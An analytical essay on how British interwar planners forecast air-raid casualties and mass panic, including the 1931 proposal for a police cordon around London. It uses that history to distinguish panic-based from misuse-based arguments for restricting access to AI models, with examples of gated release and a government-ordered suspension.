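# Expected mass panic as a reason to restrict access to AI: the evidence of Britain's air-raid forecasts and the proposed cordon around London

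## The argument from expected panic

In the 1920s and 1930s, British officials planning for a future war expected bombing to cause mass panic among civilians, above all in London. Their plans rested on the theory of the knock-out blow, which held that massed bombers could defeat a country within days or weeks, before it had fully mobilised. According to *The Next War in the Air* (Holman, 2014), this theory became a consensus during the 1920s and close to an orthodoxy in the 1930s. Both pacifists and militarists accepted it. In 1931 a government committee on evacuation saw its task as preventing "a disorderly general flight" from the capital and suggested throwing a police cordon around it, according to *The Expected Consequences*, a chapter of Richard Titmuss's official history of wartime social policy (1950). Bombers attacked London for eight months from September 1940.

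The officials reasoned that an emergency was coming, that the public would panic in it, and that the authorities should therefore restrict what the public could do. Someone could defend limits on access to powerful AI systems in the same way. Most people who defend such limits argue instead that a few users would do great harm with these systems. The two arguments are easy to confuse, but they need different evidence.

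### The planners and the dates

Four British bodies were involved in preparing for air attack. The Committee of Imperial Defence planned for war, and one of its sub-committees coordinated air raid precautions (ARP, the official name for civil defence against bombing) from 1924 to 1935. The Air Staff, the officers at the head of the Royal Air Force, estimated how many tons of bombs an enemy could drop. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, dealt with the police and had an ARP department from April 1935. The Ministry of Health had to find hospital beds for the wounded, and in November 1938 it took over the planning of evacuation. As Titmuss (1950) explains in *The Expected Attack*, the ministry had to accept the Air Staff's figures for the size of the attack and work out what followed from them.

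The main dates are these:

- 1917–18: German aeroplanes raid London eighteen times, and on many nights more than 100,000 people shelter in Underground stations.
- 1924: The Air Staff settles on fifty casualties per ton of bombs, and the first ARP committee predicts that the effect on morale will far exceed the physical damage.
- 1931: The evacuation committee expects a general flight from London and suggests the cordon.
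- 1937–38: The Air Staff sharply raises its estimate of German bombing power, and in September 1938, when the Munich crisis brings war close, the government hands out 38 million gas masks.
- September 1939: Britain goes to war and the government's evacuation scheme begins, but no mass attack on London follows.
- 7 September 1940 to 10 May 1941: German bombers attack London night after night, on the dating that Jones (2016) gives in *Air raids and the crowd*.

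### What counts as panic

Scholars have never agreed on what "panic" means. In *The Sociology of Panic*, the disaster sociologist E. L. Quarantelli (2001) sorted their definitions into two groups. In the older group, which comes from everyday speech, panic is an extreme and groundless fear. In the other, it is flight in which people set aside even the strongest social norms, so that parents abandon young children to save themselves. *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters* (Aguirre, 2025) counts five current uses of the word, including the psychiatrist's panic attack and the "moral panic", in which part of the public demands protection from a group it believes to be dangerous. A book extract that Social Science Space (2020) published during the COVID-19 pandemic emphasises over-reaction as what separates panic from fear and flight.

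Panic here means flight or other action driven by acute fear, in which people disregard others and the likely results. The definition requires conduct, which a witness can report, as well as a state of mind. It drops the requirement that the fear be groundless, because people being bombed have good reason to be afraid, and the requirement would rule out almost all panic in air raids by definition. The term "mass panic" remains somewhat vague. Aguirre reports a complaint by the sociologists William Feinberg and Norris Johnson that writers who use it leave unclear whether they mean many individuals who each panic or some property of the crowd as a whole. The British forecasts make most sense on the first reading, as claims about how many people would panic.

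One possible case of panic occurred during the raids of 1917–18, when a rush to a shelter in the East End of London killed fourteen people and injured fourteen more. Even this counts as panic only if people pushed on without regard for those in front of them, because a crush can kill people without panic if the crowd is too dense.

Several other things look like panic from a distance:

- Fear is a feeling. Titmuss (1950), in *Argument of Strain*, describes people in bombed towns who dreaded lying awake and listening for the whine of the next bomb. They were afraid, whatever they then did about it.
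- Prudent flight is leaving a dangerous place in reasonable order. During the Munich crisis 150,000 people went to Wales, and a Home Defence sub-committee reported this as a "premature panic migration", a phrase that Titmuss (1950) quotes in *Preparations*. Going to Wales when war looks likely is not panic in itself. It would matter how people went, and whom they left behind.
- Disorder is a breakdown of public order from any cause. In April 1939 the War Office gave its generals an example of the work they might face: hungry people in the suburbs rushing the soup kitchens. Hunger is enough to explain that.
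- Low morale is wider than any of these. Morale is the willingness of civilians to keep working, obey the law and support the war under attack. A man who stays away from an undamaged factory because he thinks the war is lost has low morale and may be perfectly calm.

Wartime observers took a while to reach a usable notion of morale. At first they tracked rumours, complaints and cheerfulness, as Mackay (2002) recounts in *Half the Battle*. By October 1941 Stephen Taylor, who ran the Ministry of Information's Home Intelligence Division, was telling colleagues to judge morale by what a person does and how he does it, rather than by what he thinks or says. Mackay's own list of the signs of low morale includes panic flight, but also strikes, absenteeism, scapegoating and a refusal to leave the shelters. Evidence of low morale may therefore have nothing to do with panic.

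### Five premises

The panic argument can be reconstructed as five premises, which the planners did not always keep separate.

1. A shock of a given size is coming. For Britain this was a claim about the German air force. By 1938 the planners were allowing for as much as 3,500 tons of bombs in the first twenty-four hours and an average of 700 tons a day for some weeks afterwards. Sound figures for the enemy's aircraft, bomb loads and bases would support such a claim. A much lighter attack would count against it, and so would a much later one, since delay gives people time to dig shelters and get used to the idea.

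2. Many ordinary people will panic when it comes. Both "many" and "ordinary" matter, since a handful of cases, or cases confined to people who were already ill, would not be enough. Reliable reports of large numbers deserting their dependants or trampling others would support the premise. Against it would stand orderly queues, help for strangers and workers who stayed at their posts, provided that the shock was of roughly the size forecast. The use of shelters settles nothing either way. On one occasion in February 1918 as many as 300,000 Londoners took refuge in the Underground, and the Committee of Imperial Defence read such reports as a warning about morale. Titmuss asks whether people were panicking at all when they went nightly to the safest place they knew, at a time when the authorities had hardly thought of precautions.

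3. Their panic will do great harm of its own. The harm has to come on top of what the bombs do. Winston Churchill told the House of Commons in November 1934 that air attack would drive at least three or four million people out of London into open country, without shelter, food or sanitation. The ARP committee of 1924 had a different harm in mind, the "moral collapse" of the people who ran the vital public services. Deaths from crushes and exposure, or power stations standing idle for want of staff, would be evidence for the premise. A fair count would then subtract the people who lived because they had left.

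4. The proposed control will reduce that harm. Fear of a stampede does not by itself pick out a remedy. It suggested a cordon in 1931, and by 1934 it had helped to produce a plan, complete with railway timetables, for moving some 3,500,000 Londoners out of the city voluntarily. The government also kept its estimates of property damage to itself, partly to avoid alarming people. The best evidence would compare places or periods with and without the control, and compare the control with gentler measures. It would have to allow for a control that makes matters worse, a possibility that disaster researchers study under the name of elite panic, meaning officials' exaggerated fear of the public and the harmful measures it leads to.

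5. The control costs less than the harm it prevents. Soldiers who keep order at railway stations are not fighting the enemy, and the Army objected to the work for that reason. The rest of the cost falls on the public, including everyone who would never have panicked: a family that meets a cordon and turns back is a family still under the bombs. Casualties among people whom a control had held in place would be the plainest evidence of a high cost. Lost work and lost trust belong in the account too, though they are harder to put on the same scale.

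A defender of the panic argument does not need to be certain of all this. Let $p$ be the probability that the shock comes and many people panic, $H$ the harm their panic would do, $r$ the share of that harm which the control would remove, and $C$ the cost of the control. On a simple expected-value view the control is worth having if

$$p \times r \times H > C.$$

A small $p$ may therefore justify a control if $H$ is large enough. Titmuss defends the planners in roughly this way when he writes that the government had a duty to consider the worst that might happen. The defence is serious but has a weakness, because $p$ is itself a product of two probabilities. If the attack has an 80 per cent chance of coming, and mass panic a 50 per cent chance of following, then $p$ is only 0.4. If $H$ is a guess, an anxious planner can always make it big enough to justify the control. The sign of $r$ is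 also uncertain, since it would be negative if a cordon caused crushes of its own. And the public bears $C$ from the day a control begins, whether or not the emergency arrives.

### The argument from misuse

According to the misuse argument, controls are needed because a few people would use a dangerous capability to do great harm. The argument does not depend on how most people behave. It would still apply if one person in a country of sixty million were willing and able to poison others and everyone else were calm and considerate.

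The argument from misuse by a few people depends on different premises. The capability must make some great harm substantially easier, and somebody must want to use it that way. The control must keep the capability from that person, who must have no equally good substitute. As with the panic argument, the control must also do less harm than it prevents. A test in which novices do dangerous things with the tool that they cannot do without it would support the argument, while free availability of the same capability elsewhere would weaken it. Reports about how crowds behave would not be evidence for or against any of these premises.

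The AI company Anthropic gave reasons of this type in April 2026 for holding back a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company feared that such abilities would soon spread, potentially beyond "actors who are committed to deploying them safely", and that cyberattacks would become more frequent and more destructive.

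The panic argument would fail if everyone kept calm, but the misuse argument would be just as strong. Some cases involve both. For example, an attacker might use an AI system to cripple a bank's software, and frightened customers might then empty their accounts at other banks. The five premises apply to the run on the banks, but the case for stopping the original attack does not depend on them.

### Limits on access to AI

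Access controls limit who may use an AI system, or which of its capabilities they may use. They are feasible because the companies that make the leading models mostly run them on computers they control. Users send requests over the internet, and the company can decide whom to serve and what the model may answer.

One form of restricted access is gated release, in which a developer gives a new model only to chosen organisations, either before releasing it to the public or instead of doing so. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to a group that included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than forty other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that defenders could find and repair flaws first. It added about 150 organisations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

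A company can also open a model to everybody and block some of its capabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic did this a week later with Fable 5, a model of the same class whose safeguards were meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Such blocks also stop some harmless work. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic manager, conceded in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) that they stop some legitimate security research.

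Companies usually remedy that by checking who a user is and what the work is for, then relaxing the blocks for those who qualify. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sorts security professionals into three tiers of access, and OpenAI was already vetting researchers and organisations by June.

Suspension withdraws a service that people are already using. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The Commerce Department used export controls to impose the restriction (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic saw no way to comply except to switch both models off for all customers. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it objected that the order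 was based on a narrow way around the safeguards, and that other public models already had the capabilities this exposed. Global access to Fable 5 was back by 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

None of these measures works on a model with open weights. The weights are the numerical parameters that a model acquires in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable computers can download the model and run it privately. The developer can no longer vet users or switch the model off, and users can remove any built-in blocks. Any limit therefore has to take effect before publication, either by keeping the weights private or by removing the dangerous capability.

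## How the forecasts of casualties and panic were made

British planners calculated how many people air attacks would kill and injure, using a method anyone can repeat. They forecast panic mostly from impressions until 1938, when a committee of psychiatrists suggested that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. The psychiatrists' figure was a multiple of the casualty forecast, so any error in that forecast carried over into theirs.

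### Fifty casualties per ton

The Air Staff started from the sixteen night raids that German aeroplanes made on London in 1917 and 1918. Titmuss gives the workings in a footnote to *The Expected Consequences*. The raids killed 270 people and injured 818, which makes 1,088 casualties, and the Air Staff believed that the raiders had dropped 21 tons of bombs:

$$\frac{1{,}088}{21} \approx 52 \text{ casualties per ton.}$$

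It rounded this to 50 and assumed that one casualty in three would die. (In the night raids themselves it was one in four.)

Other raids would have given very different ratios. *The Expected Attack* puts the ratio at sixteen casualties per ton for the whole country over the whole war, and at 121 for the two daylight raids on London. Sixteen was surely too low for London, because it averaged in bombs that fell on thinly populated places, and 121 came from two bad days in the summer of 1917. The night raids were a reasonable choice, but they were a small sample. Edgar Jones (2015) recounts in *Air-raid casualties in the First World War* that on 28 January 1918 a bomb went into the basement of Odhams Printing Works, which people were using as a shelter, killing 38 of them and injuring 85. Those casualties make up more than a ninth of the total used in the calculation.

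The tonnage was doubtful too. Titmuss notes that the official history of the air war, H. A. Jones's *The War in the Air* (1935), put the weight of bombs in these raids at about 24.5 tons. That brings the ratio down to about 44. (Titmuss prints 45, apparently a slip.) And 158 of the casualties were not the work of German bombs at all. Britain's own anti-aircraft shells killed 13 people and injured 117 as they came down, and the other 28 were the victims of the shelter rush in the East End. Without them the sum becomes

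$$\frac{1{,}088 - 158}{24.5} = \frac{930}{24.5} \approx 38 \text{ casualties per ton.}$$

It was right to leave people hit by shell fragments out of the per-ton figure, because their number depends on how many shells the gunners fire and does not rise in proportion to the tonnage of bombs. A planner might still have objected, since shells would fall on London in the next war as well.

The Air Staff's report also contained clerical errors. It printed the total as 1,098, which hardly matters, and in another calculation it used 532 injured instead of 432. The correct number matches the injured in the daylight raid of 13 June 1917, so the error probably inflated the daylight ratio of 121 without affecting the figure of 50.

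These problems do not discredit the ratio. Going from 50 to 38 lowers it by about a quarter, and at least one error may have run the other way, because many of the German bombs had failed to explode and planners in 1937 could not count on that happening again. Treating the ratio as fixed was a worse mistake. Titmuss points out that under heavy bombing London's population would shrink within days, as people died, went to hospitals outside the city or left. Each further ton would then fall among fewer people. The planners extrapolated a very long way when they took the casualty rate from night raids that had averaged about a ton and a half each and applied it unchanged to two months of bombing at several hundred tons a day.

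### How the tonnage grew

The heaviest German raid of the First World War dropped three tons of bombs on London. Estimates of what an enemy could drop in a future war began at 75 tons a day and increased. The table lists the estimates Titmuss found in the files and the number of casualties each implies at fifty per ton.

| Year of estimate | Tons of bombs expected | Casualties at 50 per ton |
|---|---|---|
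| 1922 | 75 a day, indefinitely | 3,750 a day |
| 1924 | 100 on the first day, 75 on the second, then 50 a day | 5,000, then 3,750, then 2,500 a day |
| 1934 | up to 150 a day in the first few weeks | 7,500 a day |
| 1937 | 644 a day, but perhaps 3,500 on the first day | 32,200 a day, but perhaps 175,000 on the first day |
| 1939 | an average of 700 a day for the first fortnight | 35,000 a day |

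To reach its 1937 figure of 644 tons, the Air Staff first estimated that by April 1939 Germany would have 2,520 front-line aircraft, including 1,710 bombers that could drop 2,250 tons a day. It assumed that a third of this tonnage would go to France, which left 1,500 tons. It then made deductions for fighters, anti-aircraft guns, counter-attacks on German bases, bad weather and forced landings, which brought the total down to 644.

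The figure of 3,500 tons for the opening day looks much more like guesswork. The Air Staff added it as an allowance for the Germans' supposed love of the "Kolossal". It is 50 per cent more than the Air Staff's estimate of everything the German bombers could drop in a day, even before deductions for France, the weather and the defences.

Multiplying these tonnages by fifty casualties per ton gave the totals. On the 1924 estimate, London would receive 1,575 tons in the first thirty days and suffer 78,750 casualties. *Strategy Without Slide-Rule*, a page on the historian Brett Holman's blog Airminded, gives nearly 80,000. By 1937 the Committee of Imperial Defence assumed that sixty days of attack would kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. At fifty casualties per ton, that total implies 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day, a little below the Air Staff's 644. The committee used the new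 tonnage within five months of the Air Staff's paper. Titmuss's *References to Unpublished Sources* dates the Air Staff's paper to 19 January 1937 and the committee's to 1 June.

The corrected multiplier of 38 would have reduced the total to a still catastrophic 1,370,000 or so. The growth in tonnage raised the forecast far more than the faulty multiplier did. In Airminded's *Repost* (2008), Holman combined the most pessimistic official assumptions of about 1938 and calculated that roughly two million people would be killed or seriously wounded in two months, about ten times Britain's total from bombing in the whole of the Second World War.

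### How officials used the multiplier

The Air Staff's experts knew that their estimates were speculative, but the officials who received them needed a number to plan hospitals and cemeteries. Titmuss found that by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the figure of fifty had come from, but they kept using it in their calculations.

The Ministry of Health worked out that it might need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds, depending on how long patients stayed. The Home Office considered mass graves and burning bodies in lime, because coffins would have taken 20 million square feet of seasoned timber a month. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

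A committee on war damage also used a multiplier, the cost of damage per ton of bombs. Air raids had done £14,250 of damage per ton over the whole First World War, but £35,000 per ton in the twelve months to May 1918. The committee used the higher figure and concluded that Britain might lose £550 million of property in three weeks, about a twentieth of the value of all its buildings and their contents.

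Secrecy probably protected the figures from criticism, since the Cabinet kept most of its planning inside Whitehall until after the Munich crisis. But outsiders probably would not have brought the figures down. In June 1939 the Air Raid Defence League, a campaigning body, published an estimate that 3,000 tons of bombs on congested districts might cause at least 200,000 casualties, or about 67 per ton.

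### What Londoners did in 1917–18

The forecast of panic also began with the raids on London. H. A. Jones describes how tens of thousands of people left the East End in the autumn of 1917 on any night that looked suitable for bombing. They studied the moon and the weather, packed their valuables and a few comforts, and set off west before any warning sounded, because they knew others would want the best places. A policeman who visited Old Street Underground station at the end of September estimated that 10,000 people were inside, with the staircases packed and barely room to walk along the corridors.

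The ARP committee of 1924 drew on reports like these for its prediction about morale. It also had better evidence, from the railways and industry, about how raids and rumours of raids affected the workforce. According to H. A. Jones, official figures for some raids showed that three-quarters of munitions workers in the warned areas stopped work during an attack, and that output stayed low for about twenty-four hours afterwards. The loss mattered because the war effort depended on shells. But stopping work when the warning sounds and coming in late the next day are signs of caution or tiredness, not of the "moral collapse" the committee was forecasting.

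The crowds in the Underground are even weaker evidence of panic. People who watched the sky, packed a bag and left early were planning ahead, and many of them lived in small houses that would not stop a bomb splinter. H. A. Jones, however, says that a "small section" of the population in the eastern districts was inclined to panic, and his summary of the night of 28 January 1918 includes a "panic rush". So the planners could point to real cases of panic, but these were hardly evidence of how Londoners in general behaved.

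Some Londoners became less frightened as the raids went on. Edgar Jones quotes a letter of October 1917 from Lilian Clark, who lived in west London: "I have got past the stage of being nervous." She worried only until her children were safe downstairs.

Stefanie Linden, a historian of psychiatry, argues in *When war came home* (2021) that air raids could cause lasting breakdowns almost indistinguishable from shell shock, the nervous collapse of soldiers at the front. Her evidence includes case records from the National Hospital in Queen Square. She also warns that wartime censors wanted stories of plucky civilians, so the absence of panic from the newspapers proves little. If Linden is right, the planners had better grounds for expecting psychiatric patients than Titmuss allows. But the patients in these records were individuals whom the raids had made ill, and their cases do not show that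 crowds would stampede.

### Theories of the crowd

Educated people between the wars already had a theory of how crowds behave. The French writer Gustave Le Bon had argued in the 1890s that a person absorbed into a mixed crowd becomes impulsive and irritable and loses the capacity for judgement. Edgar Jones's article on air raids and the crowd summarises a further argument, which the London surgeon Wilfred Trotter made in his best-selling *Instincts of the Herd in Peace and War*. Trotter thought that instinct draws people together in danger but would not hold them together for long without discipline. Because civilians lack the training and chain of command that soldiers have, he thought prolonged danger would turn them into an "undisciplined civil mob".

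This fitted the planners' worries well, but the same book could support the opposite conclusion. Trotter thought that a country could make its people more cohesive by finding them useful roles and reducing the separation between classes. Titmuss cites him as evidence of British endurance, because in 1916 Trotter had credited English society with a "resistant nucleus of moral power" that its enemy lacked.

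A 1917 article in *The Lancet* on air-raid psychology kept to the theory of crowds, although its observations of Londoners under bombing did not fit that theory very well. Linden reports that the article said individuals adapt to raids but crowds tend to be "impulsive, mobile, unstable", which is close to Le Bon's vocabulary. It then praised the conduct of the British public and concluded that extreme reactions had not been common.

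Sir Maurice Hankey, the Secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, expected panic for a different reason. He thought that the public had no idea what a large-scale war would bring, and that "general panic" would follow when they found out. He at least named a specific cause, surprise. The obvious remedy was to tell people what to expect, but for most of the period the government withheld that information.

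Titmuss finds it odd that military planners rarely considered wholesale panic in their own armies, while civil planners constantly considered it among civilians. The supposed reason for the difference was soldiers' discipline.

### The knock-out blow in Parliament

The theory of the knock-out blow combined the two forecasts. Bombs would wreck the services on which a great city depends, and panic among the population would complete the collapse. In 1931 the evacuation committee plotted where 100 tons of bombs might fall on London in a day, and concluded that they might put out of action every main-line railway terminus, half the important power stations, and much of the gas, water and telephone supply. London and its surroundings held about nine million people, a fifth of the population of Britain, and the planners thought of it as the country's nerve centre.

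Two speeches fixed the idea in the public mind. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader, told the House of Commons that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombing. "The bomber will always get through," he said. He also asked, according to the text of the speech on Airminded, whose morale the opening bombardment would shatter quickest. He thus saw the next war as a contest over which civilian population could endure more.

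Airminded's *It's that quote again — II* (2019) describes a later debate in which nobody, including Baldwin, disputed the phrase. Baldwin thought it proved that Britain needed as many aircraft as its rivals, but Labour concluded that such aircraft were useless.

The record of the First World War was less one-sided. According to H. A. Jones, 43 German bombers set out on the last aeroplane raid on England, in May 1918. At least 19 reached London, and seven of the 43 did not return. Some 500 aeroplanes tried to reach Paris during the war, but only about fifty, or one in ten, succeeded in bombing it, because they had to cross the Allied lines and so gave ample warning. London was harder to protect because raiders could approach unseen over the sea.

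In November 1934, while pressing the government to strengthen the air force, Winston Churchill predicted that three or four million people would flee London. Hansard (1934), the official record of Parliament, shows that he said this directly after a passage on incendiary bombs. He called the effect on people's minds "not less formidable" than the fires. He said the crowd would be larger than any army ever fed and moved, and that looking after it would absorb most of Britain's small army.

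Churchill's figure of three to four million was between a third and 45 per cent of the people in and around London. He did not explain it in this passage. He was forecasting that people would flee, not necessarily that they would panic, and the trouble he foresaw would have arisen even if they had all left London in good order.

### Three mental casualties for every physical one

In mid-1938 a group of eminent psychiatrists from London's teaching hospitals and clinics formed a committee on mental health services in wartime. Eighteen of them signed its report, which went to the Ministry of Health on 11 October, shortly after the Munich crisis. They suggested that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. They wanted treatment centres in the bombed areas, clinics open day and night on the outskirts of cities, special hospitals and camps further out, and mobile teams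 of psychiatrists.

Titmuss translates this into three to four million cases of "acute panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions" in the first six months. It is not clear which official figure to triple. Three times the 1,200,000 injured is 3.6 million, which falls within his range, but three times all 1,800,000 casualties is 5.4 million. Both totals include a good deal besides panic. Someone who develops a tremor or cannot sleep after a raid may need a doctor but is not taking part in a mass panic.

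Other specialists were just as gloomy. The medical director of one London clinic wrote in September 1938 that an "immediate inundation" of neurosis was certain after the first raid, if not before it. The head of another institute warned that London had enough trained psychiatrists for only "a few teaspoonfuls" of the likely patients. Many offered the government their services. The Ministry of Health regarded cases of neurosis as inevitable and wanted to restrict treatment to the severe ones, so that the rest would not swamp the hospitals. Burney (2012), in *War on fear*, confirms that people widely expected mental casualties to outnumber physical ones. He quotes a broadcast by the psychoanalyst Edward Glover, who told BBC listeners that modern war would revive fears inherited from their remotest ancestors and that they might behave like little children. (The epidemic did not arrive, as Durodie,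 Jones and colleagues confirm in *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*.)

Not every specialist thought that ordinary people were at risk. John Rickman, a physician who wrote about air raid precautions with the First World War in mind, described panic as a complete loss of self-control in which a person's social ties temporarily break down. He believed that only people with neurotic conflicts dating from infancy were in real danger of it, and that even they would regain their self-control, though Linden thinks he was too optimistic about their recovery. On Rickman's view, mass panic would require either a very large number of predisposed people or some way for their panic to spread to everybody else.

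Titmuss searched many thousands of government papers from the 1920s and 1930s for the basis of the official fear of panic. Apart from an occasional reference to the First World War or to Spain, he found hardly a hint that it rested on much besides "instinctive opinion". Later readers could find the mistakes in the figure of fifty casualties per ton because it came from a count, but they could not check the three-to-one ratio in the same way because it did not.

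Yet the government made this fear central to its plans. In 1937 it made maintaining morale the first aim of air raid precautions, and that November the Home Secretary told the Commons that the primary job of his Air Raid Precautions Bill was to insure the country against panic. The same fear led to the suggestions of a police cordon and troops for London.

### The evidence on the other side

The Spanish Civil War was the best available test of both forecasts, because it involved modern aircraft and a large city. In March 1938, raids on Barcelona reportedly caused 3,000 casualties with 42 tons of bombs. At the end of the year, the ARP Department used these raids to raise its estimate from 50 casualties per ton to 72. It knew that 1,000 of the casualties had died, but it arbitrarily counted half of the rest as "badly injured" and half as "slightly injured". It used these figures to calculate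 how many first aid posts and rescue parties each district would need.

About six months later the Home Office received figures for almost the whole war in Barcelona. The city had taken 730 tons of bombs, and each ton had on average killed 3.5 people and injured 13.7, a total of 17.2 casualties. The March raids had been very untypical, accounting for less than 6 per cent of the tonnage but nearly a quarter of the casualties. The new ratio was close to Britain's overall figure of sixteen casualties per ton in the First World War.

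Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the departments concerned saw the lower figure, or what they made of it if they did. Until November 1938 the Home Office had no regular arrangement for passing Spanish reports to the Ministry of Health. The lower ratio arrived only around the middle of 1939, which left planners a few months at most before the war. They had put the higher figure, which came from a few days' bombing, straight into their formula, but may never have used the lower one, though it covered nearly the whole Spanish war.

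Some of the psychiatrists who predicted an epidemic of neurosis cited Spain in support. In May 1939 the Ministry of Health obtained information from Professor Mira, who held the chair of psychiatry in Barcelona. He had seen no marked increase in acute psychoses or neuroses, and hysteria and severe anxiety were very rare. He reported a large number of injuries from wild driving and stressed how much people needed sleep. Titmuss records this in a footnote and mentions no change of plan as a result.

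Barcelona received about as much bombing in the entire war as the Air Staff expected Britain to receive in a day, so Mira's report could not rule out panic under the attack that the planners had in mind. But the planners had been willing to extrapolate from the raids of 1917–18, which were lighter still.

Titmuss also mentions the War Office inquiry into shell shock, which reported in 1922 that the First World War had produced no new nervous disorders, only ones doctors already knew from civilian practice. He counts this as evidence that might have reassured the planners, but it is weak evidence, because the inquiry's finding was about which disorders occurred, while the psychiatrists of 1938 were predicting how many people would suffer from them.

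H. A. Jones's history ought to have carried more weight. He wrote it under the direction of the Historical Section of the Committee of Imperial Defence, the body that was planning for air attack, and it came out in 1935. Besides giving the corrected tonnage, Jones wrote that the raids had been neither powerful nor sustained enough to show whether bombing could cow a population, and that for the most part they had strengthened national resolve. He thought they had still been well worth Germany's while, because they tied up guns, aircraft and thousands of men in Britain and cut munitions output. Two years later the same committee estimated 1,800,000 casualties, still in effect assuming fifty for each ton of bombs.

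### The duty to consider the worst

Titmuss does not condemn the planners for this. He says they had a duty to consider the worst, and points out that they could not have known the attack would come a year later than they feared and be far lighter. If the attack had come when they expected and been as heavy as they expected, their anxiety about morale might not have looked so mistaken.

This argument is a good defence of the hospital plans. Planners deciding how many beds to prepare need to consider a bad case as well as a likely one, and preparing too many mostly wastes money. The argument works less well when planners combine several bad cases. The casualty forecast assumed a very heavy attack, kept up for sixty days, with no fall in the casualties per ton, and the psychiatrists then tripled the result. The probabilities multiply, as they do for the attack and the panic. If four assumptions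 were independent and each had a one in five chance of being correct, all four would be correct only once in 625 times. These assumptions were not fully independent, so the real odds were better than that, but nobody seems to have worked them out. Titmuss himself says that officials sometimes came to treat possibilities as facts.

The defence is weakest for the forecast of panic, because a needless cordon could cause deaths, whereas spare hospital beds do little harm.

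## The police cordon and the request for troops

In 1931 officials suggested a police cordon around London. Soldiers came into the discussion more than six years later, when the Commissioner of Police in London asked for some 17,000 to help control crowds, but nobody seems to have proposed a cordon of troops.

The police cordon and the request for troops are easy to confuse, because Titmuss describes them within a few lines of each other and both came from the same fear. Edgar Jones, in his article on air raids and the crowd, quotes a 1931 phrase, "a disorderly general flight", and two sentences later writes that "plans were laid" to draft troops into London, as if the cordon and the troops were part of one scheme. Titmuss describes only a request for troops and nine months of talks about it. Spartacus Educational's *The Blitz* goes further, claiming that the government kept much of the Territorial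 Army, Britain's part-time force, at home to preserve law and order. But the Commissioner had asked for regular soldiers, and the Territorials had other work at home. In March 1938, two Territorial divisions with a planned strength of 48,000 were responsible for anti-aircraft guns and searchlights, according to Hansard's *House Of Commons* (1938).

### The cordon of 1931

The Committee of Imperial Defence, which had discussed evacuation on and off since 1924, appointed a sub-committee on the subject on 16 February 1931. *References to Unpublished Sources* gives a paper of 17 April as the source for the cordon, so the idea came up within about two months. The sub-committee's members were so sure of a mass flight that they felt unable to continue until somebody had decided "how control of the population was to be exercised". They saw their problem as one of public order, so they suggested enlarging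 the police force and throwing a cordon around the capital. After consulting the Commissioner and the Home Office, the planners agreed to prepare a scheme that assumed police control. Titmuss does not say that anyone approved the cordon itself.

The sub-committee may not have used the word "cordon". Titmuss quotes its phrases about flight and control but paraphrases the suggestion itself. He doesn't say where the cordon would run, how many constables it would need, or what orders they would have for dealing with people trying to leave.

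Titmuss's two summaries of the paper make it hard to tell whether the police were to hold people in or regulate their leaving. A footnote in *The Expected Consequences* gives the purpose as preventing "this panic flight", which sounds like holding them in. In *Preparations*, the police were to "control evacuation", which sounds more like letting them out in an orderly way. The difference greatly affects how much harm the control would do, because a family that only has to wait at a checkpoint may lose no more than a few hours, and may even get away faster if the police keep the road clear.

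A closed ring around London would have needed roughly 33,000 constables. A circle ten miles from Charing Cross, in the centre of London, is about 63 miles round, so one constable every ten yards would mean about 11,000 on duty at any moment, in three eight-hour shifts. Checkpoints on the main roads and at the railway stations would need far fewer, but anyone on foot could walk around them. Regulation would therefore have been more practicable than a closed ring, which favours reading the proposal that way, though the sub-committee may not have worked this out.

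### Police control and voluntary evacuation

By June 1934, when the sub-committee finished its report, it had an evacuation plan. It expected that some 3,500,000 people, about three-quarters of inner London's population, would need to leave. They would go voluntarily, in complete families where possible, to lodgings in private houses within fifty miles, and the police would control the movement. Titmuss's summary of the report includes no cordon.

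The railway timetables support the milder reading of the cordon's purpose, since a body that wanted to keep Londoners in would hardly have planned their evacuation. But three years had passed, and the members may have changed their minds. In the plan, "voluntary" meant that nobody would have to go, but not necessarily that everyone could leave at any time and by any road. The plan left about 1.2 million people in inner London, presumably including those who ran the power stations, the water supply and the railways. The ARP committee of 1924 had feared the "moral collapse" of these workers. If the police were to stop anyone from leaving, it would most likely have been them, but Titmuss does not say what the sub-committee intended.

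The planners gave much more thought to getting people out of London than to receiving them elsewhere. They put the cost to the government at about £920,000 a week, or roughly 5s. 3d. for each of the 3.5 million refugees. They also assumed that most of the counties around London could take in as many refugees as they already had inhabitants. Titmuss calls this assumption optimistic. He blames the neglect of reception largely on secrecy, which prevented the planners from consulting the local authorities that would have had to house the refugees.

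Little followed for several years. In December 1935 a Home Office minister told the Commons that the government had made no decisions on evacuating London, and promised that the department would consult the Metropolitan Police (Hansard, 1935).

When the Air Staff raised its estimate of German bombing power in January 1937, the Home Office concluded that the case for moving "non-essential persons" had become stronger. It wanted to save lives and to "lessen the danger of panic and stampeding". Officials had treated a mass departure mainly as a danger in 1931, but now saw an organised departure as a way to reduce that danger. They still expected panic, and doubted whether the police, with their other wartime duties, would have enough men to control it.

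### The Commissioner's request

In November 1937 the Home Secretary, Sir Samuel Hoare, told the Commons that evacuation plans already existed. According to *Air Defence* (1937), a report in New Zealand's *Ashburton Guardian*, the *Daily Mail* called this the first disclosure that the government was considering a large-scale evacuation. The talks about troops began the following month and stayed private.

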